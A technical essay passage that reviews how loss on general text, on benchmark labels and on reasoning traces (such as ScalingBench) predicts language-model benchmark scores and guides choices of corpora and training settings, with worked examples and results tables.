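The model with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 possible pairs. In the remaining pair, the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less. The agreement may be good partly because a single company trained all seven models within the same year, and so probably used similar methods after pretraining. Later models also tend to benefit from improvements of every kind, so loss might rank them well even if reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gain.

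In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate the effects of pretraining loss and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the capability index from that loss and the release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. At a fixed loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace didn't depend on lower loss. The 90% figure comes from the same 19 models used to fit the formula, so it doesn't show how well the formula would predict a new model's score.

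Ivanov also measured loss on three kinds of text (web pages, program code and a miscellaneous mixture), and the result hardly depended on which one was used. The choice of text mattered much more in Lourie and colleagues' results, probably because developers of recent models all train on broad mixtures that include plenty of code, whereas C4 has almost none. The validation text matters most when the candidate models were trained on very different corpora, as they often are when a developer is choosing between corpora.

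Even among OpenAI's models, the relationship between loss and capability has changed. From GPT-4o to o3, the capability index rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by 27.4 points while loss fell by 0.141. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, but according to 机器之心, the capability index has not risen correspondingly faster. A curve fitted to either period would give badly wrong forecasts for the other.

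Some of this may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that predicting the next token of held-out code isn't the same as completing tasks, but is struck by how well the curve still matches the models' perceived performance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, perhaps without correcting for it, and that the company admits the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

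Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make loss look worse without making the finished model worse. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or replace next-token prediction with another objective. Kaplan describes these changes as ways to evade a limit on loss, but developers could also make them for ordinary technical reasons and unintentionally distort a comparison, as the mixture of training objectives probably did in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns some tokens a probability of zero.

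## Measuring loss on the correct answer

To measure a task while keeping the smoothness of loss, a developer can compute the loss only on the benchmark's reference answers, given the questions. These answers are called labels.

Measuring loss on the correct answer can reverse a choice between corpora. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, compares the training data for two generations of Olmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. After 500 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Olmo 3 data had a higher loss on C4 web pages than one trained on the Olmo 2 data, but a lower loss on mathematics problems and Python exercises.

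### Several measures for one item

Take the earlier question about which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system, and suppose two models give the answers these probabilities:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing mask (correct) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Safety goggles | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Rubber gloves | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Lead apron | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Let p be the probability of the correct answer, and suppose that answer has 2 tokens and 14 bytes. Researchers use all of the following measures:

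| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | −ln p ÷ tokens | 1.61 | 1.26 |
| Bits per byte | −ln p ÷ (bytes × ln 2) | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Probability of the correct option | p | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total probability | Sum over all four options | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Normalised probability | p ÷ total probability | 40% | 32% |
| Margin | p − probability of the best wrong option | +0.01 | −0.04 |
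| Accuracy | 1 if the margin is positive, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

Model B looks better on the first four measures (lower is better for the two losses), and model A on the last three. Model B assigns high probability to pieces of safety equipment, but it gives a wrong piece a higher probability than the correct one.

On a single question, loss falls whenever the probability of the right answer rises, but averages of the two over a whole benchmark can rank models differently. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on one question and 0.001 on another. If the smaller probability rises to 0.01, the average probability goes from 0.2505 to 0.255, while the average loss falls from 3.8 to 2.6. Average probability mostly reflects questions where the model already gives the right answer a high probability, and average loss is more sensitive to the hard ones.

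### Forecasting a large model from a ladder of small ones

The standard forecast predicts general loss from compute and then converts it into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, put loss on the correct answer in the middle instead. The developers of Llama 3 had already done this for one benchmark, the harder part of ARC. Bhagia and colleagues wanted a cheaper method that would work for many individual benchmarks. It has four steps:

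1. Train a "ladder" of small models with the same design and data as the target. Theirs had 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for 16 models in all.
2. Measure each model's loss on the correct answers in bits per byte, and fit L(N, D) = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each benchmark gets its own five constants.
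3. Fit an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy, Acc(L) = a ÷ (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b. This step uses about 1,400 points, because checkpoints from the middle of training count too.
4. Put the target's N and D into the loss formula, and put the resulting loss into the curve.

For example, on a four-option test with invented constants a = −0.75, b = 1, k = 6 and L₀ = 0.7, a loss of 1.0 gives an accuracy of 36%, a loss of 0.7 gives 63%, and a loss of 0.5 gives 83%. An error of 0.03 in the forecast loss shifts the predicted accuracy by about 3.4 points in the middle of the curve, at a loss of 0.7, but by only 1.6 points at a loss of 1.0.

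Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on two Olmo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens and one with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The larger model has ten times as many parameters as the top of the ladder and saw about twenty times as many tokens. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute that the two targets took together. The benchmarks were all multiple choice, and the evaluators scored the answer text rather than the letters. PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks and Social IQa about social situations. The errors in the table are percentages of the true value:

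| Benchmark | 7B: loss forecast | 7B: curve, given the true loss | 7B: full forecast | 13B: full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Social IQa | 4.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| ARC, easier part | 13.3 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
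| ARC, harder part | 7.0 | 7.6 | 16.9 | 17.5 |

On the first four benchmarks, the forecasts came within about 2 percentage points of the true accuracy for both models, a small error for such a long extrapolation. On PIQA and Social IQa, though, the full forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the curve alone, so errors in the two steps partly cancelled out. On the harder part of ARC, the errors added up, and the forecast was about a sixth too low. The average error over all eight benchmarks was about 4 points.

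To judge in advance which forecasts to trust, Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking how much the loss on each benchmark varies over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Over ten benchmarks, including two they had left out of the main test as too noisy, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the curve's error for the 7-billion-parameter target. But one of those two, WinoGrande, had by far the largest variation and the largest error. Without it, the correlation in their published figures drops to about 0.33, so the variation is a weaker warning sign than it first appears.

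Bhagia and colleagues also tried general loss on C4 in place of loss on the answers. It did worse on HellaSwag, where the error for the smaller target rose from 1.4% to 4.5%, and on MMLU, where the error for the larger target rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. It did far better on the harder part of ARC, where the error for the smaller target fell from 16.9% to 1.4%. These results fit the earlier evidence that general loss is a reasonable guide when only size and training length change. They still recommend loss on the answers as the general rule, because C4 may happen to resemble some of these benchmarks and would probably be less useful for tasks in other domains.

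Fitting accuracy directly to N and D, without the intermediate loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points. A later direct fit succeeded with a different formula, so the errors may have come from the formula rather than from skipping the intermediate loss.

### Choosing among 25 corpora

Magnusson and colleagues built the DataDecide models to study how to choose the best of several recipes, a question that forecasting one recipe's score doesn't answer. They trained the models on 25 corpora, which include well-known collections such as C4, FineWeb and Dolma, along with altered versions. Some of these leave out a source, such as program code or Reddit. Others keep only documents a quality filter rates highly, or mix two collections in different proportions. They trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the common ratio, because developers now often train small models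 for longer to make them cheaper to use.

The target was accuracy at 1 billion parameters on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, scored by answer text. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked the corpora by the small models' accuracy, decision accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute they spent. A partly trained checkpoint of a larger proxy was as good a guide as a fully trained smaller one that had used the same compute. How much compute a developer needs depends heavily on the benchmark:

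- The easier part of ARC gave useful rankings with about 100,000 times less compute than the target.
- HellaSwag, Social IQa and WinoGrande gave little information until the proxies passed some size, and then improved steadily.
- BoolQ did no better than chance until the "proxies" were unfinished checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

They then ranked the corpora by the small models' answer probabilities, but still judged the large models by accuracy. For small models, the probability of the correct option was a better guide than accuracy on five of the ten benchmarks, and the choice of measure made little difference on the others. With probabilities, proxies that used 0.01% of the target's compute, about what it takes to train their 10-million-parameter model, ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. This result isn't directly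 comparable with the similar figure for accuracy at 150 million parameters, which takes about 2% of the compute, because that figure was for the average of all ten benchmarks.

Total probability worked about as well as the probability of the correct option, even though it includes the probability of wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that total probability may show whether a model was trained on text from the benchmark's subject area. If so, small models with high answer probabilities may be unable to answer the questions. The measure could still be useful, because a large model trained on a corpus with plenty of relevant text is likely to answer them correctly.

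Probabilities lost their advantage as the proxies got bigger. Once the proxies used at least a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy, margin and normalised probability tended to work better, and on some benchmarks the rankings by probability got worse with more compute. A developer with enough compute to train large proxies may therefore do better with plain accuracy, at least on benchmarks where the proxies score well above chance.

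Magnusson and colleagues also tried four benchmarks that require generated answers. On HumanEval and MBPP, which test programming, the small models' accuracy did not reliably show which corpus was better, but the probability they gave the reference answer identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs. On GSM8K and Minerva MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, neither measure did much better than chance. When the large models were also judged by answer probability, the small models' answer probabilities identified the better corpus for mathematics in more than 80% of pairs. The small models could therefore predict which corpus would give the large models higher answer probabilities in mathematics, but not which would help them solve more problems. One likely reason is that the large models, with 1 billion parameters, solve so few of these problems that their ranking by accuracy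 is mostly noise.

The researchers also fitted eight kinds of forecasting curve to each corpus, including simplified versions of Bhagia and colleagues' method, and picked the corpus with the highest forecast. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora using models of one size. The standard version missed the true accuracy by 3.1 points on average. If the errors for two corpora are unrelated, the forecast gap between them would typically be wrong by about 4 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar corpora. Ranking at a single size can't detect that one corpus will overtake another at larger scale. Its good results suggest that such reversals seldom mattered between these proxies and a target of 1 billion parameters, but they could matter more for a target of 70 billion.

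Because the models are public, other researchers have used them to test their own measures without repeating the training, which took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours.

### Signal, noise and bits per byte

In *Signal and Noise*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI define the two parts of their ratio for judging benchmarks as follows:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score

noise = standard deviation over the last few checkpoints ÷ average score

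Signal is the spread in scores between models trained with similar compute, for example on different corpora. Noise is the variation in scores between checkpoints of a single run, or the average of that variation over several runs. Both are divided by the mean score. If models score between 30 and 36% with an average of 33%, and a typical run varies by 1 point between checkpoints, the signal is 6/33, or 0.18, the noise is 1/33, or 0.03, and the ratio is 6. Measuring noise this way requires no extra training. To check that it also reflects other kinds of randomness, the researchers trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between these runs.

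The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone had much relation to it. The researchers then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte on the correct answer. The table shows the ratios for models with 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy for 150-million-parameter proxies with 1-billion-parameter targets.

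| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC, harder part | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |
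| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. But the two decision-accuracy columns have different targets, because each tests how well the small models' results predict the large models' results on the same metric, either the usual score or bits per byte. The rise on GSM8K from 46.0% to 76.7% therefore doesn't mean that a developer can tell which corpus will produce the better problem solver. Magnusson and colleagues' results on mathematics, from the same collection of models, suggest that developers still can't predict this from models of this size.

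The same caution applies to forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, where bits per byte had a smaller relative error than accuracy on 73% of benchmarks. Bits per byte is easier to forecast because it needs only the loss formula, without the S-shaped curve that accuracy also requires.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee correct rankings either. BoolQ has one of the highest ratios for bits per byte, yet it ranks only 62.3% of pairs correctly. Signal depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so one or two unusual corpora could produce a high ratio even if the rest were hard to tell apart.

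Some easier changes keep accuracy as the measure. Keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, even though it left far fewer questions. The discarded subjects may be of lower quality. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About 7 would be there by chance, so this is weak evidence. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints also helped slightly on most benchmarks.

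*Olmo 3* (2025) describes Base Easy, a set of tests that scores small models by bits per byte on the correct answers and can distinguish between models with as few as 190 million parameters. The developers report that it ranks pairs of small models in the same order as their main test suite, which includes the usual scores. Heineman explains that they chose the mixture of training texts by training many models with 30 million parameters on random mixtures, fitting a formula that predicts bits per byte on each benchmark from the mixture, and searching for the mixture with the best predicted result. This procedure favours text that resembles the benchmarks. It is a mild form of training on the test task, so some of the gain may not carry over to tasks outside the test suite.

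Most of this evidence comes from one institute. *Signal and Noise* reuses both the DataDecide models and Bhagia and colleagues' ladder, so its agreement with the earlier studies isn't independent confirmation.

### What a label leaves out

Including the wrong options in the measure has not worked reliably, even though accuracy depends on them. When Bhagia and colleagues used a loss that accounts for wrong answers, their forecast error on MMLU rose from about 1% to between 18 and 20%, although forecasts for some other benchmarks improved. In DataDecide, normalised probability and margin were no better than accuracy at small model sizes on the benchmarks where plain probability helped. A very small model's preferences among the options may be mostly noise, so including them would make the measure noisier.

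The loss on a label also depends partly on whether the model has learned the format. Most of a small model's training text looks different, since web pages seldom contain a question followed by the word "Answer" and a bare phrase or number. Bhagia and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, which should help, but very small models may not benefit much from them. The problem is worse when comparing corpora, because some contain more text in this format than others. For instance, one DataDecide corpus is a version of Dolma without Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. Removing Flan could raise the loss on labels even if the model learned just as much about the subjects.

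The shortest labels are the least informative about reasoning. Suppose a question asks how many pencils stay sold if a shop sells 12 boxes of 6 pencils and customers return 5 pencils. The label is 67. A capable model would write out 12 × 6 = 72 and 72 − 5 = 67, but the loss on the label measures how probable "67" is immediately after the question, before any working. A small model could lower this loss just by learning that such answers tend to be whole numbers up to 100. Training on a corpus that improved the model's multiplication might not lower the loss at all if the model still needed to write out the steps.

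Longer reference answers avoid that problem but introduce another, since a task can have many correct solutions. If the task is to write a program that sorts a list, a model may give the reference program a low probability because it gives a higher one to a different program that works equally well. Some benchmarks don't provide a reference solution, so *Olmo 3* used OpenAI's o4-mini model to generate solutions for programming tasks in 16 languages. A small model's score on those tasks then depends partly on how closely its training text resembles o4-mini's programming style.

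## Conditional loss on reasoning traces and labels

Short labels omit the reasoning that leads to them, and few benchmarks supply it. The developers of MiniCPM therefore had a stronger model write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step solution, for every question. They then measured how well small models predicted the trace and the label together.

### Why the MiniCPM team changed its measure

The team first chose its training settings by general-corpus loss. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, describe "wind tunnel" experiments, named after the practice of testing aircraft designs before building them. In one experiment they trained models with 9, 30 and 170 million parameters at six batch sizes (the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters) and recorded the loss on C4 web pages. The best batch size grew as the loss L fell:

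batch size in tokens = 1.21 × 10⁹ ÷ L^6.24

This gives about 1.3 million tokens at a loss of 3.0 and 4.0 million at a loss of 2.5. Another experiment compared learning rates on models with 40 million to 500 million parameters. The best rate was near 0.01 at every size, and 0.01 also gave the lowest loss in a check at 2.1 billion parameters. Neither experiment involved a task.

By the next year the team had given this up. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the technical report on a later generation of the models, explains that loss on public pretraining corpora doesn't accurately reflect task performance. Benchmark scores couldn't replace it, because most of the wind tunnel models scored no better than chance. The team therefore wanted a set of texts on which a tiny model's loss would still help predict a large model's score.

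*MiniCPM4* gives no example of a setting the team got wrong by relying on C4 loss. The evidence for the change comes mostly from other groups' experiments, and few of the failures in those experiments involved batch size or learning rate.

### How the loss is calculated

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, describe the method, and *MiniCPM4* calls the resulting collection ScalingBench. It takes four steps:

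1. Take a question from a benchmark. If it is multiple choice, include all the options in the prompt.
2. Have GPT-4o write out the reasoning that leads to the answer.
3. Append the benchmark's own label.
4. Give the small model the question, and compute its loss on the tokens of the reasoning and the label.

If x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the trace followed by the label, the average loss is

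L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Xiao and colleagues write the loss as the negative log-probability of the answer given the instruction, but their published values are presumably averages per token. Most lie between 0.1 and 0.4, which would be far too low for a total over a whole solution.

The loss excludes the question, so a model can't lower it just by getting better at predicting how people phrase questions. For multiple-choice items, Xiao and colleagues rejected two simpler measures. Loss on the text of the right option ignores the wrong options, and loss on the answer letter alone is unstable because it depends on one token. ScalingBench instead gives the model all the options and measures its loss on an analysis of them followed by the answer letter.

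Here is an invented example. A box holds 6 eggs, and someone buys 7 boxes and breaks 2 eggs. How many are left? The reference trace is "7 × 6 − 2" and the label is 40. Two small models try the problem on their own. Model A adds 7 and 6 and answers 13. Model B multiplies them, forgets the broken eggs and answers 42. Both score zero. Now give each model the question and the reference solution, counting every symbol as one token:

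| Token | Probability from A | Probability from B | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| × | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| − | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 40 (label) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Average | | | 1.24 | 0.77 |

Model B has a clearly lower loss because it is closer to choosing the right operations and better at working out the result. If the models sampled their answers, A would produce this exact solution 0.06% of the time and B 0.96%. An accuracy test would need many attempts to detect that difference, whereas computing the loss takes one pass over the text.

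The table also shows two ways in which this loss differs from solving the problem. At each token, the model is given the correct solution so far, even if it would have made a mistake earlier. Model A gets credit for predicting "2" after a minus sign that it would almost never have written. The loss therefore measures how well a model continues a correct solution, not whether it can find and fix its own mistakes.

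The other difference is that the label has little effect on the average loss. It is one token in six here, but a real trace might have 150 tokens. If a model raised the probability of the label from 1% to 100% and changed nothing else, the average loss over 151 tokens would fall by only 0.03. In practice, ScalingBench measures how well a model predicts GPT-4o's reasoning.

### Converting the loss into a score

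Xiao and colleagues forecast scores in the same two steps that Bhagia and colleagues used for loss on the labels alone. They trained models of six sizes, from 5 to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and fitted a similar formula for the loss, but without the constant floor E. They then converted loss into a score with an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) of the same form. On a mathematics test where scores range from 0 to 90%, an invented curve with its midpoint at a loss of 0.25 and a steepness (k) of 20 gives:

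| ScalingBench loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.43 | 2.4% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% |
| 0.30 | 24% |
| 0.20 | 66% |
| 0.10 | 86% |

A small model whose loss falls from 0.43 to 0.40 gains about 2 points, which the noise in a 500-question test could easily hide. The same fall near the middle of the curve would add about 13 points.

Most of the small models score at chance, so Xiao and colleagues couldn't fit this curve to them. They used well-trained MiniCPM-3 models and their checkpoints instead, ranging from half a billion to tens of billions of parameters. A developer without such a collection couldn't fit the curve, but wouldn't need it to choose between settings. The predicted score always rises as the loss falls, so the setting with the lowest loss also has the highest predicted score.

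With the floor left out, the predicted loss goes to zero as models and data grow without limit. Zero loss would require a model to predict exactly which words GPT-4o chose, even though a solution can be worded in many ways. If there is a floor, a long extrapolation could underestimate the loss and overestimate the score. Xiao and colleagues don't report how much a floor would change their forecasts.

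Xiao and colleagues mainly wanted to compare how efficiently developers use parameters. They inverted both formulas to find how many parameters a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would need to match a given model's score. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 4-billion-parameter reference model has a "capability density" of 2. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. This trend isn't a test of whether the loss indicates task performance, because the calculation takes the benchmark scores as given, and the researchers warn that some developers tune their models to the benchmarks.

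### Testing the curve on larger models

Xiao and colleagues fitted their curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and tested it on two much larger ones. They show results for three tasks and consider the predictions for the larger models effective. *MiniCPM4* reports a wider check on seven benchmarks: MMLU, the Chinese tests C-Eval and CMMLU, the mathematics test MATH, HumanEval, MBPP, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench.

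*MiniCPM4* fits a curve for each benchmark to its team's own models, which have 0.36 to 4 billion parameters. It reports that two models left out of the fit, with 7 and 80 billion parameters, are also consistent with the curves. The 80-billion-parameter model is 20 times the size of the largest model in the fit, so this is a real extrapolation.

The models also came from different periods and learned from different data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the corpus shifts the curve that links general loss to task loss. If one ScalingBench curve holds for several corpora, the measure avoids part of that problem. The size of that part depends on how different the corpora were, but *MiniCPM4* doesn't describe them, and models from one team may well have shared much of their data.

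The check tests only the second step of a forecast, predicting scores from loss. The team measured the loss of the 7- and 80-billion-parameter models directly, then used the curve to predict their scores. A developer planning a large run has to extrapolate the loss as well, because the model doesn't exist yet.

*MiniCPM4* plots the fit but doesn't report average errors or rank correlations. It also doesn't plot C4 loss against scores for the same models. ScalingBench loss follows performance across a wide range of model sizes in the plots, but general loss often does too, so they don't show whether ScalingBench loss is a better predictor, or by how much. All the models share a vocabulary, so their losses per token are comparable.

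### Two losses that disagree

One experiment in *MiniCPM4* does put general loss and ScalingBench loss side by side. The team compared two ways of choosing a learning rate. StepLaw is a published formula that predicts the best settings from model size and data, based on experiments that took about 1 million GPU hours. The alternative, μP, rescales the model's internal computations so that the best learning rate for a small model also suits a large one, and the search took 32 GPU hours. The team trained eight pairs of models, and the lower loss in each pair is the better one:

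| Parameters | Training tokens | Training loss, StepLaw | Training loss, μP | ScalingBench, StepLaw | ScalingBench, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 4 billion | 2.1834 | 2.1797 | 0.4310 | 0.4434 |
| 150 million | 10 billion | 2.0335 | 2.0491 | 0.3897 | 0.3915 |
| 150 million | 20 billion | 1.9608 | 1.9666 | 0.3685 | 0.3677 |
| 360 million | 20 billion | 1.8510 | 1.8547 | 0.3383 | 0.3371 |
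| 360 million | 40 billion | 1.7755 | 1.7721 | 0.3172 | 0.3196 |
| 360 million | 100 billion | 1.7274 | 1.7174 | 0.3004 | 0.3045 |
| 700 million | 40 billion | 1.6956 | 1.7091 | 0.2984 | 0.3013 |
| 700 million | 100 billion | 1.6391 | 1.6419 | 0.2805 | 0.2789 |

The two losses rank the methods differently in six of the eight pairs, and all six are close comparisons. Across the whole table the losses agree well, because both fall as models get larger and train for longer.

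The two losses disagree on the winner in six of the eight comparisons, but this could be chance. Most of the gaps are tiny, and if each loss picked its winner by a coin flip, they would disagree at least this often about one time in seven. The team didn't repeat the runs with new random seeds. The comparison also doesn't include task scores, so it can't show which loss made the better choice. *MiniCPM4* concludes that neither method is consistently better and prefers μP because its search takes much less compute.

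### Predicting results after reinforcement learning

Evidence from a later stage of training suggests that loss on reasoning traces can provide information that scores don't. Developers who fine-tune a model on written solutions before reinforcement learning tend to pick the version with the best score, assuming it will still be best after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025) tested this assumption in experiments that took more than a million GPU hours.

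Researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on mathematics solutions written by stronger models, varying the number of examples and the number of passes through them. They then applied reinforcement learning to each version and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks. Repeating the same examples kept raising the score after fine-tuning, but often hurt the results of reinforcement learning. The Mistral model's fine-tuning score rose for up to four passes through the data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two passes.

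As the model trained on the same examples more times, its loss on held-out solutions stopped falling and eventually rose steeply, a sign that it was memorising the examples. Models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues used this pattern to predict final results and compared it with two other predictors, the score after fine-tuning and pass@64 (the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct).

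| Prediction based on | Rank correlation, Llama | Rank correlation, Mistral | R-squared, Llama | R-squared, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Loss on held-out solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The R-squared values come from fitting each predictor on a random half of the fine-tuned models and testing it on the other half, repeated 100 times. The values for Mistral varied a lot between splits.

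Pass@64's success fits Chen and colleagues' idea of coverage. Suppose a model solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts. Its success rate per attempt is 1.6%, but the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 69%, so reinforcement learning has a correct solution to reward. A model that has memorised one way of solving problems may succeed more often on a single attempt but have fewer alternatives when that way fails. It would also tend to give low probabilities to unfamiliar solutions, which would explain why its loss rises. Kang and colleagues show the correlation but don't test this explanation.

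Their loss isn't reliable for comparing models fine-tuned on different data. In a second group of experiments, they trained models on the shortest solutions, the longest, random samples or mixtures of these. Each set had its own held-out solutions, so a lower loss could simply mean that those solutions were easier to predict. They therefore didn't use the loss to choose between the sets. Pass@64 still worked, with rank correlations of 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the score after fine-tuning.

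These models are much larger than most proxies, and they had already learned to solve some of the problems. A pretrained model with 100 million parameters may fail all 64 attempts at nearly every problem, which would make pass@64 useless and leave the loss as the only one of the three measures that still varies. The experiments don't show whether the loss would predict anything at that size. They used a model to predict its own later results, not those of a larger model.

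### Wording, other solutions and synthetic text

ScalingBench avoids one difficulty that Kang and colleagues met, because every model predicts the same solutions. But a shared text can still resemble one model's training data more than another's, as C4 and program code did in Lourie and colleagues' comparison of corpora. A model could then have a lower loss because it writes like GPT-4o, without being any better at solving the problems.

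Average loss on a reasoning trace can improve more when a model learns the phrasing than when it learns the arithmetic. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens, of which 10 are part of the calculation and 90 are phrases such as "first, we find the total number of eggs". One model learns the phrasing and lowers its loss on each of the 90 tokens by 0.1, so its average loss falls by 0.09. Another learns arithmetic and doubles the probability of each of the 10 calculation tokens, but its average loss falls by only 0.07. The first model's loss improves more, although it learned nothing about the problem.

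A model's loss also rises when it gives probability to correct solutions that differ from the reference. In the egg problem, both models gave "7" a probability of 0.5, a loss of 0.69 on that token, perhaps because they gave nearly as much to "6", which begins the equally correct "6 × 7 − 2". Suppose that on a longer problem, a model always produces one of ten correct solutions, each 100 tokens long and equally likely. Its total loss on any one of them is the logarithm of 10, or 2.3, which is 0.023 per token. A model that always produces GPT-4o's solution has a loss of zero on it, though both models always get the answer right. The difference of 0.023 is almost twice the largest gap in ScalingBench loss between StepLaw and μP.

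If all the candidate models divide their probability among solutions in the same way, the extra loss cancels out of the comparison. This is likely when the models share a corpus and differ only in size or learning rate, but much less likely when their corpora differ, especially if one contains synthetic text (text written by a language model). If a developer added thousands of solutions in GPT-4o's style to the corpus, the ScalingBench loss would probably fall whether or not the model had learned to solve anything new. But text in that style usually includes real worked solutions, so training on it may improve the model's mathematics as well as its match to GPT-4o's wording.

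These are inferences from how the loss works, and neither Xiao and colleagues nor *MiniCPM4* tested them. One test would be to reword a corpus in GPT-4o's style and check whether the loss falls further than the score rises. Models from different periods fall on the same curve, which is mild evidence against a large effect, since a model with an unusually low loss for its ability would fall off the curve. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how much synthetic text was in each model's training data.

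Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, computed a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on reasoning traces and compared it with the scores of larger models. They used traces from GPT-4o, and switching to traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro made no meaningful difference. In preliminary experiments, removing traces that led to a wrong answer barely helped. They also found that the labels appended to traces and stock formatting phrases make the loss a weaker predictor of the larger models' scores.

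The comparison of trace writers shows that the measure doesn't depend on GPT-4o in particular. It is less useful for choosing a corpus, because all the models in that experiment were trained on the same data and differed in size and training length. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a corpus that happened to suit one writer's style would gain an advantage. The three writers may also explain solutions in similar ways, in which case replacing one with another would leave most of the bias in place.

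The MiniCPM team uses ScalingBench mainly to choose training settings, where this bias should be smallest. To choose data, *MiniCPM4* describes taking a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, training it on 10 billion more with the candidate text making up 30% of the mixture, and measuring how much its benchmark performance improves. Each test takes about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model of that size from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Because the model is nearly fully trained before the test begins, it can score above chance on many benchmarks, so the team can judge the data by task results instead of loss.

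## Weighting the tokens of a reasoning trace

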